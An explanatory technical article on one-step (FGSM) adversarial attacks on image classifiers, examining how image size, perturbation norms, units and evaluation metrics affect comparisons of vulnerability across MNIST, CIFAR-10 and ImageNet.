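# One-step adversarial attacks on image classifiers: how image size, input dimension and dataset scale affect vulnerability

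## The one-step attack, the three kinds of image, and how to compare perturbation sizes

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The changed image, called an adversarial example, often looks the same as the original to a person. Of the common attacks, a one-step attack requires the least computation. It computes once how the classifier's error depends on each pixel, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They argued that it works partly because an image contains so many values that thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output.

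If that is right, larger images should be easier to attack. Researchers disagree about why this might be so. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) attribute it to the way networks respond to large inputs, and reject theories that attribute it to high-dimensional data as such. The question is hard to test because the usual image datasets differ in much more than image size, and published attacks use several units for perturbation size and several measures of success.

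### From an image to a loss gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), each between 0 and 1. The input dimension d is the height times the width times the number of colour channels, so each point of a colour picture contributes three values (red, green and blue). From these numbers the network computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1:

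pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The classifier picks the class with the largest pₖ, and that value is its confidence. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the softmax gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier picks the first class with 84% confidence. The formula does not guarantee that such answers are right 84% of the time.

The loss, J, measures how badly the classifier does on an image whose true class is y. It is usually the cross-entropy, J = −log p_y, which is 0 when the classifier gives the true class a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the first class is correct. If a perturbation shifts the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1, the loss rises to 1.05 and the classifier predicts the second class instead.

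The loss gradient, g = ∇ₓJ, lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. Training uses gradients too, but there the image stays fixed while the weights of the network change. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a network, yields all d entries of g in one backward pass. For a softmax classifier with cross-entropy loss they have a simple form:

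g = Σₖ pₖ (∇fₖ − ∇f_y)

Each wrong class contributes the direction that raises its logit relative to the true class's logit, and classes with higher predicted probability get more weight.

### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, the budget. The allowed images then form a d-dimensional box around x with sides of length 2ε. Finding the point of that box with the highest loss is hard, since the loss of a deep network is a complicated function. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with its linear approximation near x. For a perturbation δ,

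J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Each δᵢ appears in only one term, so the attacker can choose each of them separately. If gᵢ is positive, the largest allowed value of gᵢδᵢ comes from δᵢ = +ε. If gᵢ is negative, it comes from δᵢ = −ε. The solution is therefore a corner of the box:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

This is FGSM. It maximises the linearised loss exactly, and the predicted rise in loss is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). With a gradient of (0.2, −0.5, 0.1), the step is (+ε, −ε, +ε) and the predicted rise is 0.8ε. The sizes of the gradient entries affect the predicted rise but not how far each pixel moves.

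The result usually has to remain a valid image, so most implementations clip values below 0 to 0 and above 1 to 1. The derivation still holds because clipping only shortens the interval from which the attacker picks each δᵢ, and the best choice remains the end of the interval in the direction of the gradient's sign.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. The loss always rises as the linear score for the true class falls, so the perturbation that lowers this score most also raises the loss most, at any ε. In a deep network, the gradient can change between the original image and the corner of the box, so FGSM may miss the point in the box where the loss is highest.

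An iterative attack, such as the one in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), takes repeated small gradient-sign steps, recomputing the gradient and clipping the result back into the same box each time. Random noise of the same size raises the loss far less because its signs are unrelated to the gradient's, so the terms gᵢδᵢ mostly cancel, whereas under FGSM none of them is negative.

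Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write FGSM with a minus sign because their version lowers the loss for a wrong class that the attacker has chosen. Unlike FGSM, another one-step attack limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of its largest entry. The best step then points along g itself, so pixels with larger gradient entries change more.

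### Digits, small colour images and photographs

Most of the evidence comes from three image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, each scaled and centred in a small grey image (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes that do not overlap (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet contains photographs, and its standard classification task uses 1,000 object categories selected for a 2012 contest.

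| Dataset | Image size | Input dimension d | Classes | Training images | Images for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 |
| ImageNet | 299×299, colour | 268,203 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 |

ImageNet has two rows because its input dimension depends on the classifier, not the photographs. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists no fixed height or width for the stored images, and each network has its own procedure for resizing and cropping them. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that is often attacked, PyTorch's *torchvision.models.inception v3* resizes the picture to 342 pixels and keeps the central 299×299.

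From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet at 224×224, d grows by a factor of 49, but so much else changes that the cause of any difference in vulnerability is unclear. The number of classes grows a hundredfold. Some ImageNet classes are very similar, such as breeds of sled dog, and Kurakin and colleagues consider confusing two of those an uninteresting mistake. ImageNet has by far the most training images in total but the fewest per class, with between 732 and 1,300, against 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and about 6,000 for MNIST. MNIST is unusual because nearly all its pixels are either ink or background.

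### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Researchers mostly use one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared change per value, ‖δ‖₂²/d. Carlini and Wagner call the ℓ2 norm a "root-mean-square" distance, but their formula sums the squared changes without averaging them. The root-mean-square distance is the ℓ2 norm divided by √d, which is 28 on MNIST and 388 on ImageNet at 224×224.

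FGSM makes the relation between these quantities simple. Without clipping, and if no gradient entry is exactly zero, every value moves by exactly ε. The ℓ∞ norm is then ε, the ℓ2 norm is ε√d and the MSE is ε². With ε = 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, the sizes are:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.031 | 0.88 | 0.00098 |
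| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 0.00098 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 0.00098 |

The same change to every pixel value therefore gives an ℓ2 norm about fourteen times larger on ImageNet than on MNIST. If the ℓ2 norm is fixed instead, the change allowed per value shrinks as the images get larger. An ℓ2 budget of 1, spread evenly, allows a change of about 9/255 per value on MNIST, 4.6/255 on CIFAR-10, and 0.66/255 on ImageNet, which is less than one brightness step.

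Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct for this with a general rule. If all d entries of a perturbation have size ε_∞, its ℓp norm is (d · ε_∞^p)^(1/p), so budgets that stand for the same change per pixel satisfy

ε_p = ε_∞ d^(1/p)

For p = 2 the factor is √d, and for p = ∞ it is 1. The rule also preserves the ratio of the image's length to the perturbation's, because ‖x‖₂ grows like √d when the typical brightness stays the same. To check the conversion between norms, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 and with ℓ∞ defences of various strengths. The results for the two norms nearly coincided when plotted against the rescaled budget.

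The correction can reverse a conclusion. If fooling a digit classifier on a typical image takes an ℓ2 perturbation of 1.5, and fooling a photograph classifier takes one of 3, the photograph classifier looks twice as robust by ℓ2 norm. But the root-mean-square change per pixel is 0.054 for the digits and 0.0077 for the photographs, so by that measure the photograph classifier looks about seven times more fragile. Both measures are correct, so a claim that vulnerability rises or falls with d means little unless we know what stays constant as d grows.

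An equal change per pixel may not be equally visible on a digit and on a photograph. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest only that their rule could match a constant threshold of human perception, and Carlini and Wagner say that no norm measures perceptual similarity perfectly. In practice, researchers allow much larger changes on digits. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, list 0.1 and 0.3 as the usual ℓ∞ budgets for MNIST and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and they found no stated reasons for these choices. Goodfellow and colleagues defend a large budget for MNIST because each pixel only has to show ink or no ink, so people can still read the digit. That is a fair argument for the budget, but attacks on MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are still very different, since the first allows almost ten times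 as much change per pixel.

Clipping adds a smaller distortion, mostly on MNIST. LeCun and colleagues fitted each digit into a 20×20 square inside the 28×28 image, so at least 384 of the 784 pixels are background with a value of 0. Clipping prevents FGSM from lowering those pixels. If the gradient is negative at half of them, 192 pixels stay at 0, and the perturbation's ℓ2 norm at ε = 8/255 falls from 0.88 to 0.76.

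### Budgets in other units

Most networks do not receive pixel values on the 0 to 1 scale. Preprocessing usually subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation σ, which leaves the picture the same but alters the number that describes any change to it. A change of Δ in pixel units becomes Δ/σ. The same 8/255 therefore appears in the literature under several values:

| Scale of the input | Size of a change of 8/255 |
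|---|---|
| Integers from 0 to 255 | 8 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.031 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.063 |
| MNIST, normalised with σ = 0.3081 | 0.102 |
| ImageNet, normalised with σ = 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for the three channels | 0.137 to 0.140 |

A single program can contain more than one of these scales. PyTorch normalises ImageNet pictures with the three channel values in the table, and the PyTorch code for Inception v3 can then convert them to the scale from −1 to 1. According to a reply in the forum thread *Question about inception v3 model*, it does this because the weights came from Google and are meant for inputs in that range.

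Dividing by σ does not change the sign of any gradient entry, so FGSM picks the same direction in either unit and only the length of the step differs. *Adversarial Example Generation*, a PyTorch tutorial (Inkawhich, 2018), shows a safe procedure for MNIST. The code computes the gradient on the normalised image, converts the image back to the 0 to 1 scale, adds ε times the sign of the gradient, clips, and normalises again before running the network on the result. Skipping the conversion and taking a step of 0.1 on the normalised image would give a pixel budget of 0.031, about a third of what was intended.

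Some well-known perturbation sizes are not in pixel units. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated FGSM on an ImageNet photograph with ε = 0.007, which they explain is the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network converts it to real numbers. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that step is 1/255, or 0.0039, so a reader who takes 0.007 as a pixel budget overstates the attack by nearly a factor of two. In one paper, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give the strength of their attacks as a percentage of the pixel range but the strength of their defences in normalised units, which the reader must multiply by 0.2 to convert to the pixel scale.

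Goodfellow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 budget is harder to convert to pixel units. They used ε = 0.1 on preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. If the preprocessing had only rescaled the pixels, and the originals had the standard deviation of about 0.2 that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report, the budget would be about 0.04, or 10/255. But preprocessing for CIFAR-10 can include whitening, which multiplies the whole image by a matrix W so that the values become uncorrelated and equally variable. A step δ in whitened units corresponds to W⁻¹δ in pixels. Each pixel's change combines many entries of δ, so it depends on their signs as well as on ε, and some pixels change much more than others. No single factor converts a whitened budget into a pixel budget, so one would have to transform the attacked images back to pixels and measure the changes.

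### Measuring vulnerability

Accuracy under attack is the share of all test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack. Images it got wrong from the start count as errors. Kurakin and colleagues divide by all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Inkawhich's code skips the attack on images that are already wrong but still divides by all 10,000 images.

Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. If A₀ is the accuracy before the attack and A the accuracy under attack, the success rate is (A₀ − A)/A₀, provided that images already misclassified stay misclassified. As *RobustBlack* (2024) notes, it equals 1 − A when the classifier starts with perfect accuracy. Otherwise, success rate and accuracy under attack can rank classifiers differently. If one classifier falls from 96% to 48% and another from 60% to 42%, the first has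 the higher accuracy under attack, yet the attack succeeds on 50% of the images it originally classified correctly, compared with 30% for the second. This matters when comparing datasets because the starting accuracies differ. Inkawhich's digit classifier starts at 98.7%, while PyTorch lists 77.3% for Inception v3 on ImageNet.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues define vulnerability more broadly, as the probability that some perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer. This includes changes from one wrong class to another, which do not affect accuracy.

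Minimum distortion is the size of the smallest perturbation, in a stated norm, that changes the classifier's answer. When researchers score classifiers against the true labels, they usually look for the smallest perturbation that leaves the answer wrong, so an image that is already misclassified has a minimum distortion of 0. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to define a curve that gives, for each ε, the share of test images whose minimum distortion is larger than ε. That share is the robust accuracy, the accuracy that would remain if an attacker always found the worst perturbation in the box. FGSM tries only one perturbation per image, so accuracy under a one-step attack can only equal or exceed the robust accuracy. Searches for the minimum distortion can also overestimate robust accuracy, because any perturbation they find may be larger than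 the true minimum.

The curve makes it clear how rankings can change. Accuracy at a budget fixes ε and reads off the height of the curve, while the median minimum distortion fixes the height at one half and reads off ε. If the curves of two classifiers cross, the answer depends on where one looks. Risse and colleagues found such crossings among five small convolutional networks with the same architecture, which they attacked on CIFAR-10 with an iterative attack. Converted from error rates, the accuracies under attack were:

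| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, ranks first in accuracy at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. The adversarially trained network classifies more than half of the images correctly at 1/255, so its median minimum distortion, as measured by this attack, is above 1/255. The median for the network with margin regularisation for several norms is no higher than 1/255. Adversarial training therefore has the higher median, but its accuracy at 8/255 is one point lower.

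Changing the norm can have the same effect. Risse and colleagues compared two regularised networks at the usual budgets and found that one was more robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and the other at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. The problem is not limited to small, old networks. Scionis and colleagues changed the budget from its usual value for a set of published defences. On CIFAR-10, 17 of them moved at least five places in the ranking under the ℓ2 norm, and on ImageNet all ten moved at least two places under the ℓ∞ norm.

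Reporting the whole curve avoids the choice of a single budget. However, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that the area under the curve depends on the accuracy before the attack, so it does not fairly compare classifiers that start from different accuracies. Most papers have not reported curves. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget.

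## How far accuracy falls on digits, small colour images and large photographs

FGSM causes many errors on all three datasets in networks trained only on unaltered images. The published error rates are not directly comparable, however, because researchers allowed much larger pixel changes on digits than on photographs.

### Error rates on each dataset

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked two MNIST digit classifiers with ε = 0.25, or 64/255. A shallow softmax classifier, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixels, misclassified 99.9% of the attacked digits. A maxout network, a deeper model whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%. Maxout networks misclassify only about 1% of unaltered digits. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images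 at ε = 0.1. This ε applies to preprocessed images, so it has no exact equivalent in pixel values.

Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%, so the maxout networks did about as well as guessing, while the softmax classifier did far worse. A linear classifier's logit gradients do not change along the step, so a longer step keeps raising the error. A logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s also did far worse than guessing, which would give an error of 50%. Its error rose from 1.6% to 99% at the same budget.

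Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training on random noise would protect a maxout network. When they trained it with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, its error under FGSM was still 86.2%. With noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε, the error was 90.4%.

For ImageNet, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give a top-1 error of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Top-1 error counts an answer as wrong unless the network's first choice is the true class. They also list the accuracy of one Inception v3 network on all 50,000 validation images at several budgets, from which the other two rows follow:

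| | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Error | 23.2% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Attack success rate | – | 47% | 49% | 51% | 52% |

These errors are slightly below the 63% to 69% range at most budgets. The network had trained for 90,000 steps, and Inception v3 usually needs at least 130,000 to reach its best accuracy. It is unclear whether that explains the difference.

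Almost all of the drop in accuracy happens at 2/255, and an eightfold increase in the budget lowers accuracy by only four more points. Kurakin and colleagues found the same pattern with another Inception v3 in their paper on printed adversarial images. Its top-1 accuracy halved at 2/255, stayed about level until 32/255, and then fell slowly to almost zero at 128/255, where people could not recognise the pictures either. The plateau is probably due more to the attack than to the photographs, since the linear approximation behind FGSM gets worse as the step gets longer.

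The error also varies somewhat between similar networks. In the larger study, Kurakin and colleagues attacked four such networks on 1,000 images at 16/255. Two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights had errors of 65% and 66%, a third with a different activation function had 70%, and Inception v4 had 62%.

On ImageNet, too, another one-step attack does more damage than FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues tried a version that steps towards the class the network considers least likely, instead of away from the true class. It cut the accuracy of a standard Inception v3 from 78.4% to 30.8% at 2/255 and to 27.2% at 4/255. This network had trained for longer than the one in the table, so the comparison is not exact, but accuracy under this attack was about ten points lower than under FGSM, a much larger gap than the difference between the two networks' starting accuracies.

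### Why the photograph classifier looks harder to fool

The error rates of 89% on MNIST and 59% on ImageNet don't establish that larger images are harder to attack, because the attacks used different budgets. The MNIST budget was 64/255, about 32 times the ImageNet budget of 2/255. The MNIST perturbation was also larger in ℓ2 norm (7.0 against 4.1), even though a 299×299 photograph has 342 times as many values as a digit.

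Lowering the digit budget to 2/255 would be a more useful comparison than raising the ImageNet budget to 64/255. The higher budget would not make the comparison much fairer, because a change of that size leaves a digit readable but badly damages a photograph. Minimum distortions give some indication of how digit classifiers would do at 2/255.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced an iterative method for estimating them. If ŷ is the class that the network currently predicts, the method approximates the distance to the boundary with each other class k as

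distance to class k ≈ |f_k(x) − f_ŷ(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_ŷ(x)‖₂

The numerator is how far class k's logit trails, and the denominator is how fast a step can close that gap. Suppose one class trails by 2 and its gap closes by 4 per unit of distance, while another trails by 3 and its gap closes by 10. The boundaries are then 0.5 and 0.3 away, so the class with the lower logit is easier to reach. DeepFool steps to the nearest boundary, recomputes the gradients there, and repeats until the predicted class changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that this usually takes fewer than three rounds.

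They also ran an ℓ∞ version on MNIST and CIFAR-10, dividing each result by the image's largest pixel value. The average on MNIST was 0.10 for LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 0.04 for a fully connected network, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The brightest pixel of a digit is close to 1, so these averages are about 25/255 and 10/255. Changing each pixel by at most 2/255 would therefore probably fool these networks on very few digits, although it makes Inception v3 misclassify nearly half of the photographs it had classified correctly.

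For the same four networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the smallest ε at which FGSM produces a 90% error. On MNIST, it was 0.26 for LeNet and 0.11 for the fully connected network. The LeNet value agrees well with the 89.4% error that Goodfellow and colleagues reported at ε = 0.25. The value for the fully connected network agrees with a result in *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Podder and Ghosh, 2024), where a small fully connected network had 10% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.1.

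Podder and Ghosh also report 12% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1 for a network with three convolutional layers, which would mean that both classifiers did about as well as guessing at the same budget. But the image quality they measured for CIFAR-10 corresponds to an MSE of 0.0138. FGSM at ε = 0.1 cannot produce an MSE above 0.01 on a 0 to 1 scale, so either the attack or the quality measurement must have used a different scale. Their MNIST figure does not have this problem.

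### Minimum distortions on all three datasets

In their main comparison, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured six networks, two for each dataset. They divided the ℓ2 norm of each perturbation by the ℓ2 norm of the image, which corrects for image size, and averaged over the test images. Next to DeepFool's result they gave the relative size of the FGSM perturbation at the smallest ε that produces an error of 90%:

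| Network | Dataset | Error before attack | DeepFool | FGSM, for 90% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 1% | 20% | 100% |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 1.7% | 11% | 39% |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 2.3% | 12% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 3.0% | 13% |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.27% | 3.5% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.19% | 4.7% |

By both DeepFool and FGSM estimates, digit classifiers need the largest relative perturbation to change their answers, CIFAR-10 classifiers need a smaller one, and ImageNet photograph classifiers need the smallest. The DeepFool estimates for digits are 41 to 105 times as large as those for ImageNet, while the FGSM estimates are only 8 to 29 times as large. For CIFAR-10, the DeepFool estimates are 9 to 16 times as large as those for ImageNet.

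The DeepFool column averages the perturbations found separately for each image, while the FGSM column gives a single ε for the whole test set, large enough that only the most resistant tenth of the images are still classified correctly. CaffeNet gets 42.6% of photographs wrong before any attack, so FGSM needs to succeed on only 83% of the rest, compared with 90% for LeNet on MNIST. This lowers the FGSM values for ImageNet slightly and makes photographs look a little more fragile than they are.

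Part of the gap between the columns also comes from the norm, because FGSM is designed for ℓ∞ and the table uses ℓ2. On the four small-image networks, the FGSM value is 3.5 to 5 times DeepFool's in ℓ2 but only 2 to 3 times in ℓ∞. On ImageNet, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report only ℓ2, the ratio is 13 for CaffeNet and 25 for GoogLeNet. The two methods therefore rank the fragility of the ImageNet networks differently, since GoogLeNet needs a smaller perturbation than CaffeNet under DeepFool but a larger one under FGSM.

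DeepFool may overestimate the minimum distortions, but this is unlikely to change the order of the datasets. Even the smallest gap between MNIST and ImageNet would close only if DeepFool overestimated the distortion about fortyfold on the digits and not at all on the photographs.

The results for GoogLeNet and Inception v3 are hard to reconcile. For a sign step, the relative ℓ2 size is ε divided by the root-mean-square pixel value of the image. That value is about 0.5 for a typical photograph, or 0.225 after subtracting the mean colour, as preprocessing often does. The FGSM perturbations for the two ImageNet networks therefore correspond to an ε of roughly 2/255 to 6/255. Perturbations of that size made 90% of GoogLeNet's answers wrong, yet Inception v3 still classified about a third of the photographs correctly at 32/255. Google developed both networks for the same task, so the choice of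 network can matter a great deal even on the same dataset.

### FGSM with most of the signs wrong or random

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) also tested all three datasets in *There Are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*. To find out how much of the gradient an attacker needs, they ran a noisy version of FGSM that uses the correct sign for the k% of values with the largest gradient entries and random signs for the rest. At k = 100, this is ordinary FGSM.

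The tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used ordinarily trained networks from two public attack challenges, and the ImageNet tests used Inception v3. Of the 1,000 images drawn from each dataset, only those that the network classified correctly before the attack counted, which left 987 from MNIST, 962 from CIFAR-10 and 792 from ImageNet. The ℓ∞ budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 12/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 (about 13/255) for ImageNet.

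When only the top 30% of signs were set correctly and the rest were random, the attack fooled about 70% of the images on each dataset. About half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 65% of all signs were correct. The equal success rates do not mean that the three classifiers are equally vulnerable, since the digits needed about six times the budget of the other two datasets. The budgets for CIFAR-10 (3,072 values per image) and ImageNet (268,203) were almost the same, so the experiment shows no clear difference in vulnerability between those two.

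Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly then repeated the experiment with ℓ2 budgets. A sign step spreads such a budget evenly, so it can be converted into a change per value:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget, 0 to 1 scale | Change per value under the ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77/255 | 3 | 27/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12/255 | 0.50 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet | 13/255 | 5 | 2.5/255 |

Under the ℓ2 budget, ordinary FGSM fooled 68% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 47% for Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3 at 2/255. On these two networks, then, the small images were easier to attack. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly note that the attack was much less successful on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 budget than under the ℓ∞ budgets. They mention no such drop for ImageNet, although the change per value shrank about as much there as on CIFAR-10. This fits the plateau that Kurakin and colleagues found between 2/255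 and 32/255.

### Measurements on newer networks

Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, attacked residual networks, in which shortcut connections carry a layer's input past the layers that follow. At ε = 0.06, or 15/255, FGSM reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of ResNet-18 from 94.98% to 18.72% and that of the deeper ResNet-50 from 94.65% to 15.78%. The image quality they report for ResNet-18 matches a change of about 0.06 per pixel value, so ε seems to be in pixel units. Their description of the training is less clear, because they say they used ImageNet weights without fine-tuning, but a network with 1,000 ImageNet outputs cannot classify the ten CIFAR-10 classes without some further training.

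These results correspond to attack success rates of 80% for ResNet-18 and 83% for ResNet-50, compared with 52% for Inception v3 on ImageNet at 16/255. Again the small-image networks did worse at nearly the same budget per pixel, although DeepFool's minimum distortions would suggest the opposite. Both can be true, because a photograph may have a very small adversarial perturbation that a single gradient step fails to find.

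John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, took three networks trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on smaller datasets. They then ran FGSM with budgets from 0.001 to 0.5 and gave the highest and lowest accuracy over that range:

| Network | MNIST, before attack | MNIST, under FGSM | CIFAR-10, before attack | CIFAR-10, under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
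| ResNet50 | 99.5% | 37–77% | 92.4% | 23–48% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.7% | 33–78% | 88.4% | 18–51% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.5% | 10–96% | 86.2% | 13–37% |

These figures may be unreliable. Assuming accuracy is highest at the smallest budget, as one would expect, a change of a quarter of one brightness step cut ResNet50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost half, which is hard to believe if the budgets are in pixel units. John and Behmanush also tested random Gaussian noise, which should do much less damage than FGSM. But for DenseNet121 on two other datasets, the noise and FGSM results are identical to two decimal places, so one of the two attacks may not have run as intended.

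These newer studies do not provide a matched comparison of the three datasets. Neither Podder and Ghosh nor John and Behmanush tested ImageNet photographs, and Evans and colleagues tested no digits. DeepFool's table covers six networks, and the newer studies have nothing equivalent for current convolutional networks or vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate.

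### What else changes along with the input dimension

The three datasets differ in too many ways for these results to isolate the effect of input dimension. For example, researchers choose networks to suit each dataset, and that choice alone has a large effect. On MNIST, with d fixed at 784, DeepFool's estimate for LeNet is almost twice that for the fully connected network, and the FGSM estimate is 2.6 times as large.

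The tasks also differ in difficulty. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' digit classifiers misclassified fewer than 2% of unaltered images, while their photograph classifiers misclassified 31% to 43%. A network that makes many mistakes probably also gets many images right by only a narrow margin, and a small perturbation is enough to change those answers whatever the image size.

A digit has nine wrong classes and an ImageNet photograph has 999, some of them very close to the right one, so an attack on a photograph has more class boundaries it could cross. Kurakin and colleagues measured top-5 error, the share of images whose true class is not among the network's five most probable. For their four networks at 16/255, it was 40% to 55%, compared with 62% to 70% for top-1 error, so in many of the top-1 errors the true class was still among the top five.

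*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) tests a defence that compresses attacked images before they are classified. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, accuracy stayed almost constant as the attack budget grew, provided the defence was effective. Accuracy fell more noticeably on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes.

The content of the images may also matter. John and Behmanush included SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Like CIFAR-10, both contain 32×32 colour images, so d is 3,072 for all three datasets. Based on the highest accuracy under FGSM for each of the three networks, the attack success rates are 27% to 28% on SVHN, 43% to 57% on CIFAR-10 and 67% to 71% on CIFAR-100. The problems with this study make the exact values unreliable, but the differences are large and in the same direction for every network, and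 the dimension of the original images cannot explain them.

In MNIST, the contrast between ink and background is much larger than a small change to every pixel, whereas the difference between two kinds of animal in a photograph can depend on faint textures. The datasets also differ in their number of training images, both in total and per class.

Even if dimension were the only cause, the results would not follow a simple rule. From MNIST to CIFAR-10, the input dimension d grows about fourfold and DeepFool's relative distortion shrinks by a factor of 4 to 9. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, d grows about fiftyfold, but the distortion shrinks by a factor of only 9 to 16. If the distortion were proportional to 1/d^a, a would be between 1.0 and 1.6 for the first comparison and between 0.5 and 0.7 for the second. Dimension may contribute to both changes, but measuring its share requires experiments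 that vary the number of pixels while keeping the pictures, classes and training set the same.

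## What happens to the classifier's confidence

An error rate does not measure how confident a classifier is in its wrong answers. Networks trained only on unaltered images are usually very confident in the errors that attacks cause, which makes it harder to catch attacked images by rejecting low-confidence answers. But confidence also depends on the scale of the logits and the number of classes, so it is a poor measure of vulnerability and hard to compare across datasets.

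### Three averages

Papers use "confidence" for three averages. True-class confidence is the probability of the correct class, p_y, averaged over all attacked images. Wrong-class confidence is the probability of the predicted class, averaged over only the attacked images that the classifier gets wrong. Overall confidence is the probability of the predicted class, averaged over all attacked images.

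Suppose a classifier gets 60 of 100 attacked images wrong, each time giving 90% confidence to the predicted class and 5% to the true one. It gets the other 40 right with 70% confidence. True-class confidence, averaged over all 100 images, is then 31%. Wrong-class confidence, averaged over the 60 errors, is 90%. Overall confidence, which is the average confidence in the predicted class over all 100 images, is 82%.

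FGSM tries to raise the loss −log p_y, so it acts directly only on the true class's probability. Average wrong-class confidence is also hard to compare across networks and budgets, because each average covers a different set of misclassified images. If a defence prevents some errors, the average over the remaining ones can change even if the confidence on those images stays the same.

### A two-class example

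With two classes, confidence depends only on the margin m, which is the true class's logit minus the other class's logit:

p_y = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A margin of 4 gives 98.2% confidence in the true class. An attack that shifts the margin by 8 turns it into −4, and the classifier now gives 98.2% to the wrong class. Smaller shifts have these effects:

| Shift | Margin after attack | Probability of true class | Confidence in predicted class |
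|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98.2% | 98.2%, right |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 88.1%, right |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 50%, tie |
| 5 | −1 | 26.9% | 73.1%, wrong |
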